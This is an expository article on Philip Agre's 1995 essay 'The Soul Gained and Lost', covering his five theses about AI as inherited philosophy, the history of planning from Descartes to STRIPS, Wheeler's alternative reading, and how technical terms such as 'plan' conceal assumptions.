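# Philip Agre's "The Soul Gained and Lost: Artificial Intelligence as a Philosophical Project"

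## What is the essay, and where did it come from?

Philip Agre's *The Soul Gained and Lost: Artificial Intelligence as a Philosophical Project* (1995) is an essay on the intellectual roots of artificial intelligence (AI). Agre trained as an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then became a social scientist. He argues that AI carries on old philosophical projects about the mind, and that the field's technical language keeps its practitioners from seeing this. He spells out the claim in five theses. The philosopher Jethro Masís (2014) quotes its shortest form, "AI is philosophy underneath", in *Making AI Philosophical Again*.

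### Publication

The essay first appeared in spring 1995 in the *Stanford Humanities Review*, volume 4, number 2, pages 1 to 19. Güven Güzeldere and Stefano Franchi edited the special issue, titled "Constructions of the Mind: Artificial Intelligence and the Humanities". Agre also put a copy on his faculty web pages, with a note that the printed version differs slightly, so the wording of a quotation can depend on which version a writer used.

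Ten years later, Franchi and Güzeldere (2005) reprinted the essay in the MIT Press collection *Mechanical Bodies, Computational Minds* (pp. 153–173). The collection includes twelve of the issue's fifteen papers, almost unchanged. Later citations of the essay as "Agre 2005" therefore refer to text from the mid-1990s.

The book grew out of the issue, and the editors had the same purpose in both. Franchi and Güzeldere believed that constructing an artificial intelligence was too large a task for any one discipline, and they wanted AI researchers and humanities scholars to re-examine the basic assumptions of both sides. AI researchers could draw on the long study of human intelligence and creativity by philosophers, anthropologists and literary critics. Humanists could learn something about rationality or the relation of mind to body from where AI had struggled and where it had advanced. In the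 book, the editors also distinguished "AI", a research programme of the later twentieth century, from the much longer history of human attempts to create intelligence.

The other contributors came from several fields. The sociologist Bruno Latour wrote *The Hume Machine* (1995) with Geneviève Teil, about a prototype workstation for social science students. They claimed that a machine can capture much of what makes a small theory hold together without formal rules if it accumulates enough context in the form of words that occur near one another. The painter Harold Cohen described his picture-making program, AARON, in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (1994). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about seeing letters and "seeing as", the sociologist Harry Collins about the structure of knowledge in humans and machines, and the artist Stephen Wilson about AI research as a form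 of art. The editors' additions for the 2005 book included an older paper by the philosopher Fred Dretske and a debate between Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett over the chess computer Deep Blue.

### Symbolic AI, search and planning

As a student, Agre learned symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules. A symbol is a token in the computer's memory, such as BREAD or TOASTER, that the programmer takes to stand for something. A rule determines which symbols the program may write, given those already in memory. The techniques that mattered most for Agre's later quarrel with the field were search and planning. Search means finding a solution by generating and testing possible sequences of steps. Planning means computing a sequence of actions that leads from a described situation to a goal, before carrying out any of them.

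To make breakfast, for example, the program starts with a list of statements about the kitchen: the bread is in its bag, the toaster is empty, and the butter is in the refrigerator. The goal is another statement, that buttered toast is on the plate. The programmer also supplies a set of elementary actions and specifies what conditions each action requires and what changes it makes. Putting bread in the toaster, for instance, requires bread in the hand and an empty toaster. Afterwards, the program deletes the statement that the toaster is empty and adds the statement that it holds bread.

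The program then searches through possible sequences of actions without carrying any of them out. It drops any sequence that includes an action whose conditions do not hold, such as spreading butter that is still in the refrigerator. When a sequence reaches the goal statement, the program has its plan: take out the bread, toast it, put it on the plate, fetch the butter, and spread it. A separate part of the system then carries out the steps in order.

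With ten possible actions at each step, a breakfast of eight steps has a hundred million candidate sequences, and a ninth step makes it a billion. Much of the craft of symbolic AI therefore lay in finding ways to avoid considering most sequences. One way is to plan in layers, settling the large steps before the small ones. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) that all plans are layered in this way. Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a chapter about his own years in AI, illustrates their idea with a morning that divides into dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each of which divides again, and so on down to actions too simple to divide. The three psychologists never gave a definitive list of those simplest actions, and according to Agre, researchers in the field never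 felt that they needed one.

Early researchers mostly tried their methods on logic and puzzles. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, wrote programs that proved theorems. Everything relevant to a theorem is in its description, but a description of a kitchen can leave out things that matter, such as mouldy bread or somebody standing in front of the refrigerator. A designer can add checks and have the program plan again after a surprise. But this approach still treats the plan as the source of order in the activity and events in the kitchen as disturbances to it, which Agre came to think was the wrong way round.

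### Agre's path into AI and out of it

Agre began college as a mathematics student and moved to computing, partly because it helped pay his school bills. He then joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT. A fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, paid for his first five years of graduate school, and later money came from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Neither funder supervised him closely. Agre writes that if the field was a servant of the military at all, it had "a wildly indulgent master", and he recalls drawing his salary through many months in which he read phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work.

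Halfway through his first year, Agre realised how little he knew beyond mathematics and computers, and he took a year off to travel and read. For some years he failed to find an original thesis topic. He tried concept learning, the problem of how a program could work out from examples what a word like "arch" covers, but every attempt led him back to a solution that others had already worked through. It arranges all possible definitions of a concept in a lattice, an ordering in which any two definitions have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. The program learns by moving about in the lattice as evidence comes in. This solution seemed inescapable to him at the time, but he later thought it was inescapable only for someone who already shared the field's ideas about concepts, evidence and learning.

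Agre had become preoccupied with planning research, so he decided to collect real examples of planning from his own life. He wrote down episodes of washing dishes or taking out the rubbish in as much detail as he could remember, and made up names for what recurred. A "hassle" was a small trouble that keeps coming back in a routine, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit in the sink. Once he had named something, he noticed it in other activities too, and writing out those episodes raised questions he had not set out to ask. Agre and his fellow student David Chapman made this a regular method. Agre kept it up for a couple of years, and the activities he recorded looked less and less like the execution of plans.

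Agre (1988) opened his doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, by objecting that computational theories of action treated contingency and improvisation as marginal, because they explained the orderliness of human activity by saying that people build and execute plans, structures much like computer programs. The objection is compatible with people sometimes making plans, but Agre thought everyday activity consists mostly of routine dealings with a familiar world.

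To find words for this, Agre went to people who said they could explain what was wrong with AI, among them the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They started him on Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. Heidegger's book belongs to phenomenology, the philosophical description of experience as people live it, and Garfinkel's is a founding work in the study of how people keep ordinary social life orderly. At first Agre could not understand either book. He says he was reading every sentence as a specification for a mechanism, because he knew no other way to read, and that he made progress only when he stopped translating and learned the two vocabularies on their own terms.

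Agre found Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge* easier to follow because its structuralism was close to technical thinking. As Agre understood it, Foucault's advice was that when two schools disagree, one should not decide which is right but ask whether both belong to a single intellectual formation, and then how that formation arose. Agre applied this to behaviourism, which refused to discuss inner mental processes, and to cognitive psychology, which had displaced behaviourism and helped to found AI. Foucault's book probably did more to prepare the historical essay of 1995 than anything else Agre read in those years.

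Agre was still expected to produce working programs, and he did. The first, RA, operated in a "blocks world", a simulated setting of labelled blocks often used in AI demonstrations. It decided what to do next by reasoning through its situation afresh, as quickly as it could, rather than planning in advance. Chapman wrote most of the second program, Pengi, which played a video game about a penguin, a maze of ice blocks and deadly bees. Pengi improvised in the same way but had a more sophisticated model of vision.

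Agre later thought that both programs had introduced methods that might last, but that both viewed their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away, just as the research they were meant to replace had done. Because Pengi had no body, it had no real location, and every part of the screen was potentially relevant all the time. The 1987 paper on Pengi was widely cited. Agre suspected this was partly because military strategists had just turned towards autonomous battlefield robots, and he admitted that he could not tell whether the same shift had influenced his own work without his knowing it.

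Agre said he left computing because he had said everything he had to say through programs. He went on to write about privacy, digital libraries, face recognition in public places, the internet and politics, and the university in the age of networks. He became a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, and edited a widely read mailing list, until he withdrew from academic life in 2009. The essay dates from the middle of his move away from computing, two years before *Computation and Human Experience*, the book that sets out his technical work and his criticism of AI in full.

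### How AI researchers regarded philosophy

Agre had spent years among people who did not think philosophy had anything to teach them. In the 1997 chapter, he writes that he often heard AI researchers describe philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as intellectually sterile, because without AI's precise methods such fields could only be vague. Leading figures therefore treated their own research as the heir to nearly all of intellectual history. This is one man's testimony, mostly from one laboratory, but it agrees with what some of the researchers published. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory for many years, and his colleague Michael Brady found the older disciplines' theories too incomplete and too vague to use.

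Agre explains carefully why intelligent people held this view. In about fifteen years they had built programs that gave precise accounts of things like reasoning and learning, and these were far more sophisticated than any earlier mechanistic philosophy. Those who had stayed up at night to get the programs running felt entitled to expect decades more progress at the same rate. Programming is also stricter than argument, because a vague description can't make a method work in a case where it fails. Researchers faced that discipline every day and saw nothing like it in philosophy seminars.

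The same experience shaped how Agre's colleagues received criticism. They would reply that critics from outside the field had failed to understand some basic point, and tell critics within it to build a better system, after which everyone would listen. Agre met an explicit rule against "criticizing other people's work", under which the only legitimate argument was that one's own program did better on a given problem. He makes a partial exception for Newell and Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which was readier to treat its claims as scientific ones that evidence could refute. For some time he tried to press Heidegger on his colleagues, and he concedes that this caused a good deal of bad will.

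A historical essay does not have to meet the demand for a better program. If the central ideas of AI come from philosophy, then researchers who call philosophy a failed project have misdescribed their own work, and any problems in those ideas may remain in the machines built on them. Agre wanted researchers to make such inquiry part of their technical work, which he called a critical technical practice, rather than give up on AI. In the 1997 chapter, he lists the tools this practice would need and cites *The Soul Gained and Lost* for the ones that philosophers, sociologists and literary critics had long used.

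## In what sense does Agre call AI a philosophical project?

Agre calls AI a philosophical project because he thinks its researchers work with inherited answers to questions about the mind, including whatever was wrong with those answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a milder claim, since a field can take up old questions and give entirely new answers. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that "AI is, in large measure, philosophy" because its researchers often deal directly with philosophical questions, such as what meaning and rationality are, or how a physical thing can draw knowledge from perception and use it to act successfully.

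### The five theses

Masís quotes the theses in full from the essay. Each depends on the one before it.

1. AI's ideas descend from philosophical ideas. This is a claim about genealogy, the line of descent by which a present idea inherits its shape from earlier ones. On its own it has few consequences. Chemistry descends partly from alchemy, and no chemist has to answer for the philosopher's stone.
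2. AI research programmes try to work out and develop the philosophical systems they inherit. Without the descent there would be nothing to develop, but researchers could have borrowed a few words and left the rest. Agre holds that they are still carrying on the old work.
3. AI research regularly runs into impasses that come from tensions inside those systems. An impasse here is a difficulty that keeps returning in technical work. A tension in a philosophy can stall a program only if the programmer has really put that philosophy into practice.
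4. Researchers should welcome the impasses as clues to the tensions behind them. A stalled program is evidence about a philosophy only if the philosophy made it stall.
5. Analysing the clues takes more than technical research, although the analysis can lead to new technical agendas as well as a new understanding of technical work. If the fault is in an inherited idea, a programmer who takes the idea for granted will go on repairing the code.

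Agre's argument depends mostly on the claim that impasses come from inherited tensions, which is also the hardest to establish. This claim does not require every program to be a piece of philosophy. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre (1997) warns critics against reading programs that way, because any particular program is full of simplifications and stopgaps that nobody believes in. Many researchers therefore feel that their critics attack positions they never held. These researchers regard a philosophical stance as a tool and drop it if it doesn't help them build something. Agre finds the inheritance in the ideas and ways of talking that persist from one program to the next. He calls computer systems "mathematized philosophical systems" in this sense, in a passage of the same book that Masís quotes.

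### From Descartes to the planning program

In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre traces AI planning back through postwar psychology to René Descartes's account of soul and body. Descartes regarded human bodies and brains as physical objects, which take up space and obey physical laws. He held that the mind takes up no space and that it interacts with the body but is not a causal mechanism. The objects it grasps best, in his view, are mathematical. On Agre's reading, the "clear and distinct ideas" on which Descartes founded knowledge were primarily mathematical ideas.

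Agre places Descartes in a line of thinkers from Augustine to Alan Turing. In a passage that Masís quotes, he says each man found new meaning in the opposition of soul and body through his own circumstances. Augustine struggled to maintain his Christian asceticism. Descartes, writing during the Thirty Years' War, described a soldier's soul overcoming his body's fear, and Turing idealised disembodied thought while being persecuted as a homosexual.

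In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) explains why AI's founders identified with Descartes rather than Thomas Hobbes, who seems a more natural ancestor because he described thinking as the working of machinery. Hobbes and the mechanists after him could credit the mind only with what the machinery of their day could plausibly do. Descartes did not have to say how anyone might build a mind, so he could lay down elaborate rules for reasoning. Nobody has mechanised his particular rules, but three centuries later the computer let engineers build rule-based systems of that general sort and still describe them as mental.

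AI's founders came to computers through wartime engineering. A servomechanism, for example, aimed a gun by repeatedly sensing where the target was and pushing the gun towards the point of interception. Psychologists such as George Miller noticed that they could describe this loop as the pursuit of a purpose and signal detection as perceptual discrimination. Information theory gave them a mathematics of communication. Each time, researchers attached a word for something mental to a piece of mathematics, and the mathematics to a working device. These devices made it scientifically respectable again to talk about inner mental life.

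A programmable computer could realise any finite piece of mathematics, but only inside the machine. Agre attaches great importance to that boundary. Researchers came to treat processes inside the computer as the counterpart of thoughts inside a mind, with the world outside both. This was a physical version of what he calls mentalism, the picture of the mind as an inner space separate from the outside world. AI's founders also changed Descartes's theory, in what Agre admiringly calls "a single brilliant stroke". Descartes thought that the mind contemplated mathematics, but they thought that the mind was itself mathematical and that the mathematics specified how the brain worked. They no longer needed an immaterial substance, but they kept the division between inside and outside.

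The later part of the history concerns action. In his outline of the book, Agre begins it with a 1951 paper by the psychologist Karl Lashley on serial order, the problem of how behaviour gets its sequence. Lashley argued that chains of reflexes could not explain an ordered activity such as speech. Agre then turns to Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program that compared the present situation with the goal and looked for actions to reduce the difference. Miller, Galanter and Pribram then extended the idea of a plan to all human behaviour. They defined a plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order" of a sequence of operations, and thought it essentially the same as a computer program. But they also used the word for a rough sketch of what someone intends to do.

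These three psychologists had no detailed theory of how people make new plans. AI researchers studied this, and generally assumed that carrying out a plan was little more than running a program. Agre traces this history up to STRIPS, the planner that Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described in 1972. Over these two decades, he finds a growing pattern of difficulties about how making a plan relates to carrying it out. Masís, drawing on a 2002 text by Agre, compares the two halves of such a system to a mind that generates the plan and a body that executes it.

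Agre borrows from Heidegger an explanation of why so many people find this picture natural. People notice an object when it is broken, missing or the wrong size, and they tell stories about their problems. They hardly notice the routine that fills most of the day, so life comes to look like a series of problems that call for thought. Agre writes that this view "first crystallized in its modern form in Descartes", but he admits that Heidegger's account is hard to evaluate and may be a "just-so story". The evidence for descent from Descartes is therefore uneven. It is good for the founders' general idea of the mind, since by Agre's account most of them openly called themselves Cartesians. For planning it depends more on resemblance, and few researchers knew they had committed themselves to a planning view at all.

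### The soul gained and the soul lost

The history suggests a meaning for Agre's title, though this is an inference from his later book and not his own explanation. Behaviourists had excluded the mind, the soul's modern successor, from scientific psychology. AI's founders regained it by building machines whose workings they could describe as thoughts and purposes. They also lost it, because a mind that amounts to a specification for machinery is part of the causal order, whereas Descartes's soul stood outside it. "Lost" may also refer to the founders' trouble explaining how thinking guides action once they had set the mind apart from the body and its familiar surroundings.

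### A robot, a box and a hundred million sequences

STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. A small problem of that kind shows what the trouble was. Suppose a robot is at its charger in room A, a box is in room B, and the door between the rooms is closed. The goal is to have the box on the floor of room A. The robot has ten possible actions: it can go to the door, the box or the charger; open, close or go through the door; grasp the box or put it down; and turn the light on or off. The shortest plan has eight steps.

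| Step | Action | What must hold beforehand | What the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the door | The door is reachable from this room | The robot is at the door |
| 2 | Open the door | The robot is at the door, and the door is closed | The door is open |
| 3 | Go through the door | The robot is at the door, and the door is open | The robot is in room B |
| 4 | Go to the box | The robot and the box are in the same room | The robot is at the box |
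| 5 | Grasp the box | The robot is at the box with its hand empty | The robot is holding the box |
| 6 | Go to the door | The door is reachable from this room | The robot and the box are at the door |
| 7 | Go through the door | The robot is at the door, and the door is open | The robot and the box are in room A |
| 8 | Put the box down | The robot is holding the box | The box is on the floor of room A |

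As with the breakfast, ten choices at each of eight steps give 10^8 possible sequences. A program that checked a million sequences a second would finish in under two minutes. If the errand took sixteen steps, there would be 10^16 sequences, and the same program would need more than three hundred years.

Programmers have good remedies for this. The robot's world has fewer than a hundred distinct situations, counting every position of the robot and the box with the door open or closed and the light on or off. A program that recognises situations it has already reached needs to examine far fewer than a hundred million sequences. But forty more boxes, each in either room, can be arranged in 2^40 ways, which is over a trillion. The program could ignore the boxes that don't matter if it had a way to identify them.

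So far the arithmetic is an objection only to exhaustive search, not to Descartes. Agre is interested in the difficulty that arises when the robot has to act on its plan. Somebody may close the door, for example, while the robot is fetching the box. If each of the eight steps has a 95 per cent chance of turning out as described, the chance that all eight do is 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. If every action can turn out in two ways, there are 2^8, or 256, possible courses of events, and a planner that prepares for all of them has far more work to do. The designer can make the plan more reliable by enlarging the search, or shrink the search by assuming that the world will not change in the meantime.

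Agre questions the division of labour that created the dilemma, in which the mind must settle the order of an activity before the body begins it. An engineer might instead respond with a faster search or a better sensor. Agre would have the robot decide afresh at each step, as his program RA did. It would then weigh ten actions at each of eight steps, or eighty in all. If it found the door closed on the way back, it would open the door, and no plan would have failed. Agre sees a plan as only one of many resources for deciding what to do now.

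This economy depends on the surroundings. The robot must be able to tell which action will help from what is in front of it, and somebody has to build in that ability. Agre concedes that his scheme would not work in a chaotic world that constantly required new decisions. But he thinks most of life consists of familiar routines, in which people can usually cope without anticipating trouble. The planning view, as he describes it, assumes a hostile world in which a rational agent has to foresee as many difficulties as it can.

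### Does an impasse show that the idea is wrong?

Agre does not deny that an idea from Descartes can be true. He limits what he expects even from his own observations of daily life: "Better descriptions of everyday life do not disprove technical ideas", he writes, though they can suggest different ones. He disagrees with colleagues who found AI's Cartesian lineage interesting but incidental. They held that a program works or fails in practice, wherever its ideas came from. Agre accepts the practical test but thinks that researchers who don't know which ideas they are testing will misread the result. On this view, researchers can use the history to decide where to look for a fault, but the evidence that there is one has to come from failures in the laboratory.

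However, those failures may have purely technical causes. The hundred million sequences came largely from a wasteful search method, and a program with a better memory avoids them without anyone having to revise an idea of the mind. Agre agrees that some difficulties are superficial and soon pass, while others are symptoms of deep confusion. His best answer is a way to tell them apart. Someone who thinks a project rests on a mistaken idea should first predict what trouble the mistake would cause in practice, then check whether it occurs. If it does, the researcher revises the idea, builds again and studies the next impasse. Without such inquiry, Agre says in a passage that Masís quotes, researchers will take "all manifestations of trouble" for technical difficulties.

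The procedure is less strict than it sounds. When the predicted trouble does not appear, Agre suggests asking why people have overlooked it, since vague language, a notation or the design of an experiment may obscure it. That will sometimes be right, but a critic who can always suppose that the trouble is hidden never has to give up the diagnosis.

Agre also compares technical work to a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving an absurdity from it. A reductio that starts from several assumptions shows that at least one is false, but not which, and by Agre's own account a program contains a great many arbitrary assumptions. He has to reply that the same failure recurs. If planners with different algorithms keep failing between making a plan and carrying it out, we have reason to suspect something they have in common. This inference is reasonable, and it is why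 the long history from Lashley to STRIPS matters to his case. Yet besides a Cartesian idea of the mind, the early planners also had slow computers and robots with poor vision in common, which might explain the failures too.

### Wheeler's Descartes

The philosopher Michael Wheeler also traces a central difficulty of AI to Descartes, but he blames a different idea. *God's Machines* (Wheeler 2008) begins with how much Descartes thought a body could do without a mind. When a person is hungry, nerve activity in the stomach is enough to start the body looking for food. Changes in the brain may produce a conscious feeling of hunger only afterwards, and reason may then revise or stop what the body has begun. Wheeler describes this body as an integrated collection of special-purpose mechanisms, some of which can adapt through experience. The intellectual historian David Bates reads Descartes similarly.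 According to Representations' *Cartesian Robotics*, a notice of his article in that journal, Bates holds that the soul gives a person flexibility by interrupting the body's automatic processes.

In these readings, the soul intervenes in activity that is already under way, whereas the planner in a system like STRIPS plans the whole activity beforehand. The body can also do far more than execute plans. This complicates Agre's account of how AI descends from Descartes. His claim of descent can still hold, because he says himself that AI's founders reworked Descartes's ideas. But the founders may have introduced the tension between making a plan and carrying it out, rather than inheriting it from Descartes.

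Wheeler also reads Descartes as less dogmatic about machines. In the *Discourse* of 1637, Descartes imagined a machine that could utter words and do some things better than people can. He thought it would still fail at others, because it would need a separate mechanism for every kind of situation, while reason is a "universal instrument". Following the scholar John Cottingham, Wheeler takes Descartes's phrase *moralement impossible* to mean impossible for all practical purposes. Descartes was still a dualist, but on this reading his argument about machines was an empirical claim that later science could overturn.

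The founders of AI made the opposite bet and tried to mechanise general-purpose reason, which according to Wheeler led them into the frame problem. In its broad form, this is the problem of how a machine can find and update only the beliefs that matter in a given situation. Wheeler illustrates it with Dennett's story of a robot that needs its power source, which is on a wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room without considering that a bomb on the wagon will come along too. An improved robot checks every side effect of every plan and so never moves. Rules about what is relevant don't help much, because the robot then needs further rules to work out which of those rules are relevant.

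A special-purpose mechanism avoids the problem. Barbara Webb built a robot modelled on the female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The robot's circuits respond only to the rhythm of that song, so it never has to sort the relevant sounds from the rest. But a collection of such mechanisms does not explain how people switch so easily between unfamiliar situations. Wheeler tentatively suggested a kind of artificial neural network in which simulated chemicals spread and change how the units behave, though he knew of no experiment showing that it could switch between situations in this way. In 2008, years before language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject, he judged Descartes's challenge essentially unanswered.

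Wheeler's account supports Agre's claim that an inherited idea can cause a technical impasse. He remarks that AI stayed broadly Cartesian when it mechanised reason, because it changed so little else about it. But Wheeler blames the idea that reason is all-purpose, while Agre blames the idea that the mind is separate from the world. The robot that pulls out the bomb fits either diagnosis, but the two lead to different remedies. Wheeler would look to more specialised and adaptable mechanisms, and Agre to programs organised around their dealings with familiar surroundings.

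## How does technical vocabulary hide philosophical assumptions?

*The Soul Gained and Lost* argues that AI's technical language hides the field's philosophical inheritance, but the five theses do not explain how. They place the philosophy "underneath", in the phrase that Masís quotes, and direct researchers to look for it outside strictly technical work. In later texts, Agre explains how the language hides it. *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* covers how researchers define and use their words, *Computation and Human Experience* covers the metaphors in those words, and *The Practical Logic of Computer Work* (2002), a chapter in a collection on computational theories of mind, explains why researchers thought formal definitions had freed them from the past.

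### How "plan" becomes a technical term

In the 1997 chapter, Agre writes that a technical term in AI has two faces, one vernacular and one formal. A researcher who reports that a program is planning a shopping trip needs the formal definition to write the program and the everyday meaning to make the result something to be proud of. Agre's texts together describe four steps by which technical terms come to hide philosophical assumptions, though he does not number them. The word "plan" goes through all four.

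In ordinary use, a plan for breakfast may be no more than a decision to have toast. The person intends to carry it out but can drop it if they find there is no bread.

The researcher first replaces the loose idea of a plan with a definition. For a planner like STRIPS, a plan is any sequence of actions in which each action's conditions hold when it is taken and every statement in the goal is true at the end. This definition leaves out the person, the intention and the moment of deciding.

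Next, the researcher builds a program that takes a starting situation and a goal and prints such a sequence. Anyone can check the result by going through the actions one at a time.

The third step is to use the ordinary word again to describe the program. The printout has the heading PLAN, and the researcher says that the program planned breakfast. Early programs were full of symbols such as REASON, DECIDE and GOAL, whose relation to what people do was, in Agre's words, "suggestive at best". Hubert Dreyfus had already argued that rules written with such words look plausible on a screen because people apply them against a background of understanding that they never state and that the computer lacks.

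Finally, the definition of a plan fits every successful breakfast, including improvised ones, so the program's success in making breakfast from a plan can make it seem that people must have such plans too. Suppose someone wanders into the kitchen and decides each action as it comes up. An observer can list the actions afterwards, and the list will meet the definition, because each action was possible when it happened and the last one left toast on the plate. To show that people work as the program does, a psychologist would need evidence that the sequence existed in the person's head beforehand and controlled what they did. The program shows only that a system could work that way.

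In the 2002 chapter, Agre calls this kind of mistake an "inscription error", a term he takes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. As Masís quotes him, it means "inscribing one's discourse into an artifact" and then discovering it there.

The word "plan" was vague from the start. Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a plan as a kind of "process", but Agre points out that neither they nor later planning researchers gave "process" a technical definition. In some places their Plan is a simple feedback loop, which tests a condition and acts until the test succeeds. Elsewhere it is a branching tree like the ones linguists draw to divide a sentence into phrases. AI researchers mostly built on the tree and turned it into a data structure that works like a program. But when they talked about people, they kept the broad sense, in which any order or purpose in someone's behaviour could count as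 the result of planning. Agre says this was just how they used the word, not a hypothesis.

This had practical benefits. A method for backtracking (undoing an earlier choice that has made a later one impossible) might begin in research on storytelling and move to automated design, medical diagnosis or shopping trips, because researchers' terms were vague enough to make these activities seem similar. The blog post *learning machine learning* also describes terms with two meanings as useful to designers, who can tell from a technique's name what part it might play in a larger system. Its author agrees with Agre that the shared name can hide differences between the technique and the human ability.

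According to Agre, AI's technical vocabulary made it very hard for researchers to think of alternatives. If someone denied that people live by executing program-like plans, colleagues took this as a denial that anything in the mind gives behaviour its order, which sounded like behaviourism. If the critic then built a program on other principles, colleagues could describe it as executing plans too and conclude that it was nothing new. Because critics were expected to prove an alternative by building it, they had to express their disagreement in the same vocabulary they were disputing.

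### Two senses of "working"

In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre distinguishes two things people mean when they say that an AI system works. In the narrow sense, a system works if its behaviour conforms to a formal specification. Names make no difference to this, and programmers often test a procedure with nonsense words, which included "blort", "quux" and "eep" where Agre studied. A breakfast planner is equally correct whether its output is headed PLAN or BLORT.

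In the broad sense, a system works when people can describe its operation with words such as "understand", "learn" or "decide", whose meanings go beyond the mathematics. This requires a community's agreement as well as a correct program. A planner can therefore work in the narrow sense without working in the broad sense. If the bread is mouldy and the description of the kitchen includes no statement about mould, the planner may still return a valid sequence of actions, but few people watching the result would say that it knew how to make breakfast.

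Agre thinks AI researchers wanted both senses and moved between them too easily. In an example from the 1997 chapter, researchers who were told that they had misunderstood human knowledge would often answer that their systems had knowledge as such, not human knowledge in particular. They would then compare the systems with people. Agre thinks they did this because they were applying the standards of engineering to words whose meanings come from human life, not because they were dishonest.

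Some AI researchers saw the danger. Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", names that make a program sound more capable than it is. Agre says such warnings had little effect because the field rewarded people for producing a mechanism together with a way of describing its operation in ordinary language.

### Why failures look technical

Researchers had a good reason to formalize everyday words, which are imprecise, because a programmer cannot build from an imprecise description. But in the 2002 chapter, Agre writes that they expected more from their definitions than precision. In a passage that Masís quotes, he says they believed they could leave behind the assumptions that their words had acquired through "the sedimentation of intellectual history".

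Anyone who believes that technical words have no history will look for the cause of a program's failure only in the algorithm, the hardware or the facts supplied to the program, and not in the words themselves. Agre goes further in *Metaphor in practice* (1997), the second chapter of *Computation and Human Experience*. He argues that technical language is unavoidably metaphorical, because it treats things in the world as if they were pieces of mathematics. He also argues that any community that thinks its language is precise and formally well defined will meet predictable kinds of trouble.

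One of Agre's cases comes from the blocks world, where his program RA operated. By convention, each block has a name such as A or B written on it, and the program uses the same names in its reasoning, so it never has to work out which block is A. A robot in a real room of unlabelled boxes would have to, and an engineer might blame its mistakes on a poor camera. Agre sees in the notation an older confusion between a representation and the thing it represents. Researchers could overlook this confusion for a long time because they had begun with logic and puzzles. A proof works equally well whether a proposition is in a program's memory or on paper, but a symbol for a box is not interchangeable with the box itself.

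The engineer would be partly right, since a better camera would help the robot tell the boxes apart. But Agre argues that someone who regards the labels as harmless notation will not think to ask what else the labels made easy. He learned this from his own program, whose difficulties he traced to how its representations of the blocks were connected to the actual blocks.

### Mentalism as a hidden metaphor

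Agre thinks a larger metaphor organizes the whole vocabulary, including the word "plan". Agre (1997) calls it mentalism in *Machinery and dynamics*, the book's third chapter. People speak of the mind as a container, with a boundary between its inside and the outside world. Perceptions cross the boundary going in, behaviour goes out, and the mind has "contents" that differ in kind from things in the world. He traces this imagery to the oldest Western ideas of the soul and to early Christian Platonists, and says it gradually became secular among Descartes's followers.

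The metaphor of the mind as a container is easy to miss because behaviourists and cognitive psychologists both accepted it. They disagreed about whether science should study what was inside.

In the 2002 chapter, Agre says that AI researchers treated perception as working backwards from sense impressions to a model of the world, action as carrying out a plan, and knowledge as having a model. When a system built this way fails, the obvious remedy is a better model, but the problem may be that it keeps an internal model at all when the robot could simply look at the world.

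The picture leaves out relationships between an agent and its surroundings, which Agre wanted AI to start from. In a passage of the 1997 book that Masís quotes, he observes that a thermometer indicates the temperature here, not "the temperature in room 11", because in room 23 it would soon show the temperature there. It needs no inner map of the building, because its position determines which room the reading is about. Agre calls his own vocabulary of involvement and participation "interactionist", and regards it as metaphorical too.

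The word "model" illustrates Agre's complaint about technical vocabulary. If a thermometer's mercury column is a very small model of the world, as a mentalist could argue, then almost anything that responds to its surroundings has a model, and the claim that knowledge consists of models no longer helps an engineer decide what to build. A mentalist could also point out that skulls and computers have insides. Agre does not deny this, but he objects to making the boundary between inside and outside the main fact about an agent.

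Agre (1997) says in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the book, that researchers go wrong when they forget that their metaphors are metaphors. He does not ask them to give up metaphors, which he says are "simply part of life".

### The practitioner's defence

Researchers have a strong answer to this criticism, since scientists constantly give everyday words new meanings. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so someone standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it. Nobody takes this to mean that physicists misunderstand effort. A planning researcher can likewise stipulate that a plan is a sequence that meets the technical definition, and treat any resemblance to the everyday word as an aid to memory.

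On this view, the field also depends on a method rather than on any one definition. Researchers build a mechanism, find out where it fails, and build the next one. Agre himself says that they expected every mechanism to prove inadequate eventually, and valued it for the problems it revealed. A failed program also exposes a bad idea in a way that an essay rarely does. Researchers would therefore, Agre says, "rather get it precise and wrong than vague and right".

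In *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, a review of the collection that contains Agre's 2002 chapter, DeJohn and Dietrich defend a similar position, though they discuss three other chapters and not his. They take computationalism to be the hypothesis that thinking is best explained as the execution of algorithms. The hypothesis does not specify a kind of representation or machine, and they say it leaves "all the hard work" to be done. They also insist that it could be proved false, either by a mind that computed something no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute, or by one that quickly solved arbitrarily large versions of problems like finding the shortest route through many cities. Yet later in the review they undercut the first of these refutations by arguing that nobody could ever establish that a machine had this power, because every test result would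 also fit a large Turing machine. A framework this general can survive the failure of any one mechanism, so such failures provide little evidence about whether the framework is right.

Agre concedes to AI practitioners that the objection "it isn't really planning" can miss the point, and that building things is a way of knowing that reading cannot replace. He calls the limits that programmers run into late at night "entirely real", and he denies that the vagueness of AI's terms is deliberate deception.

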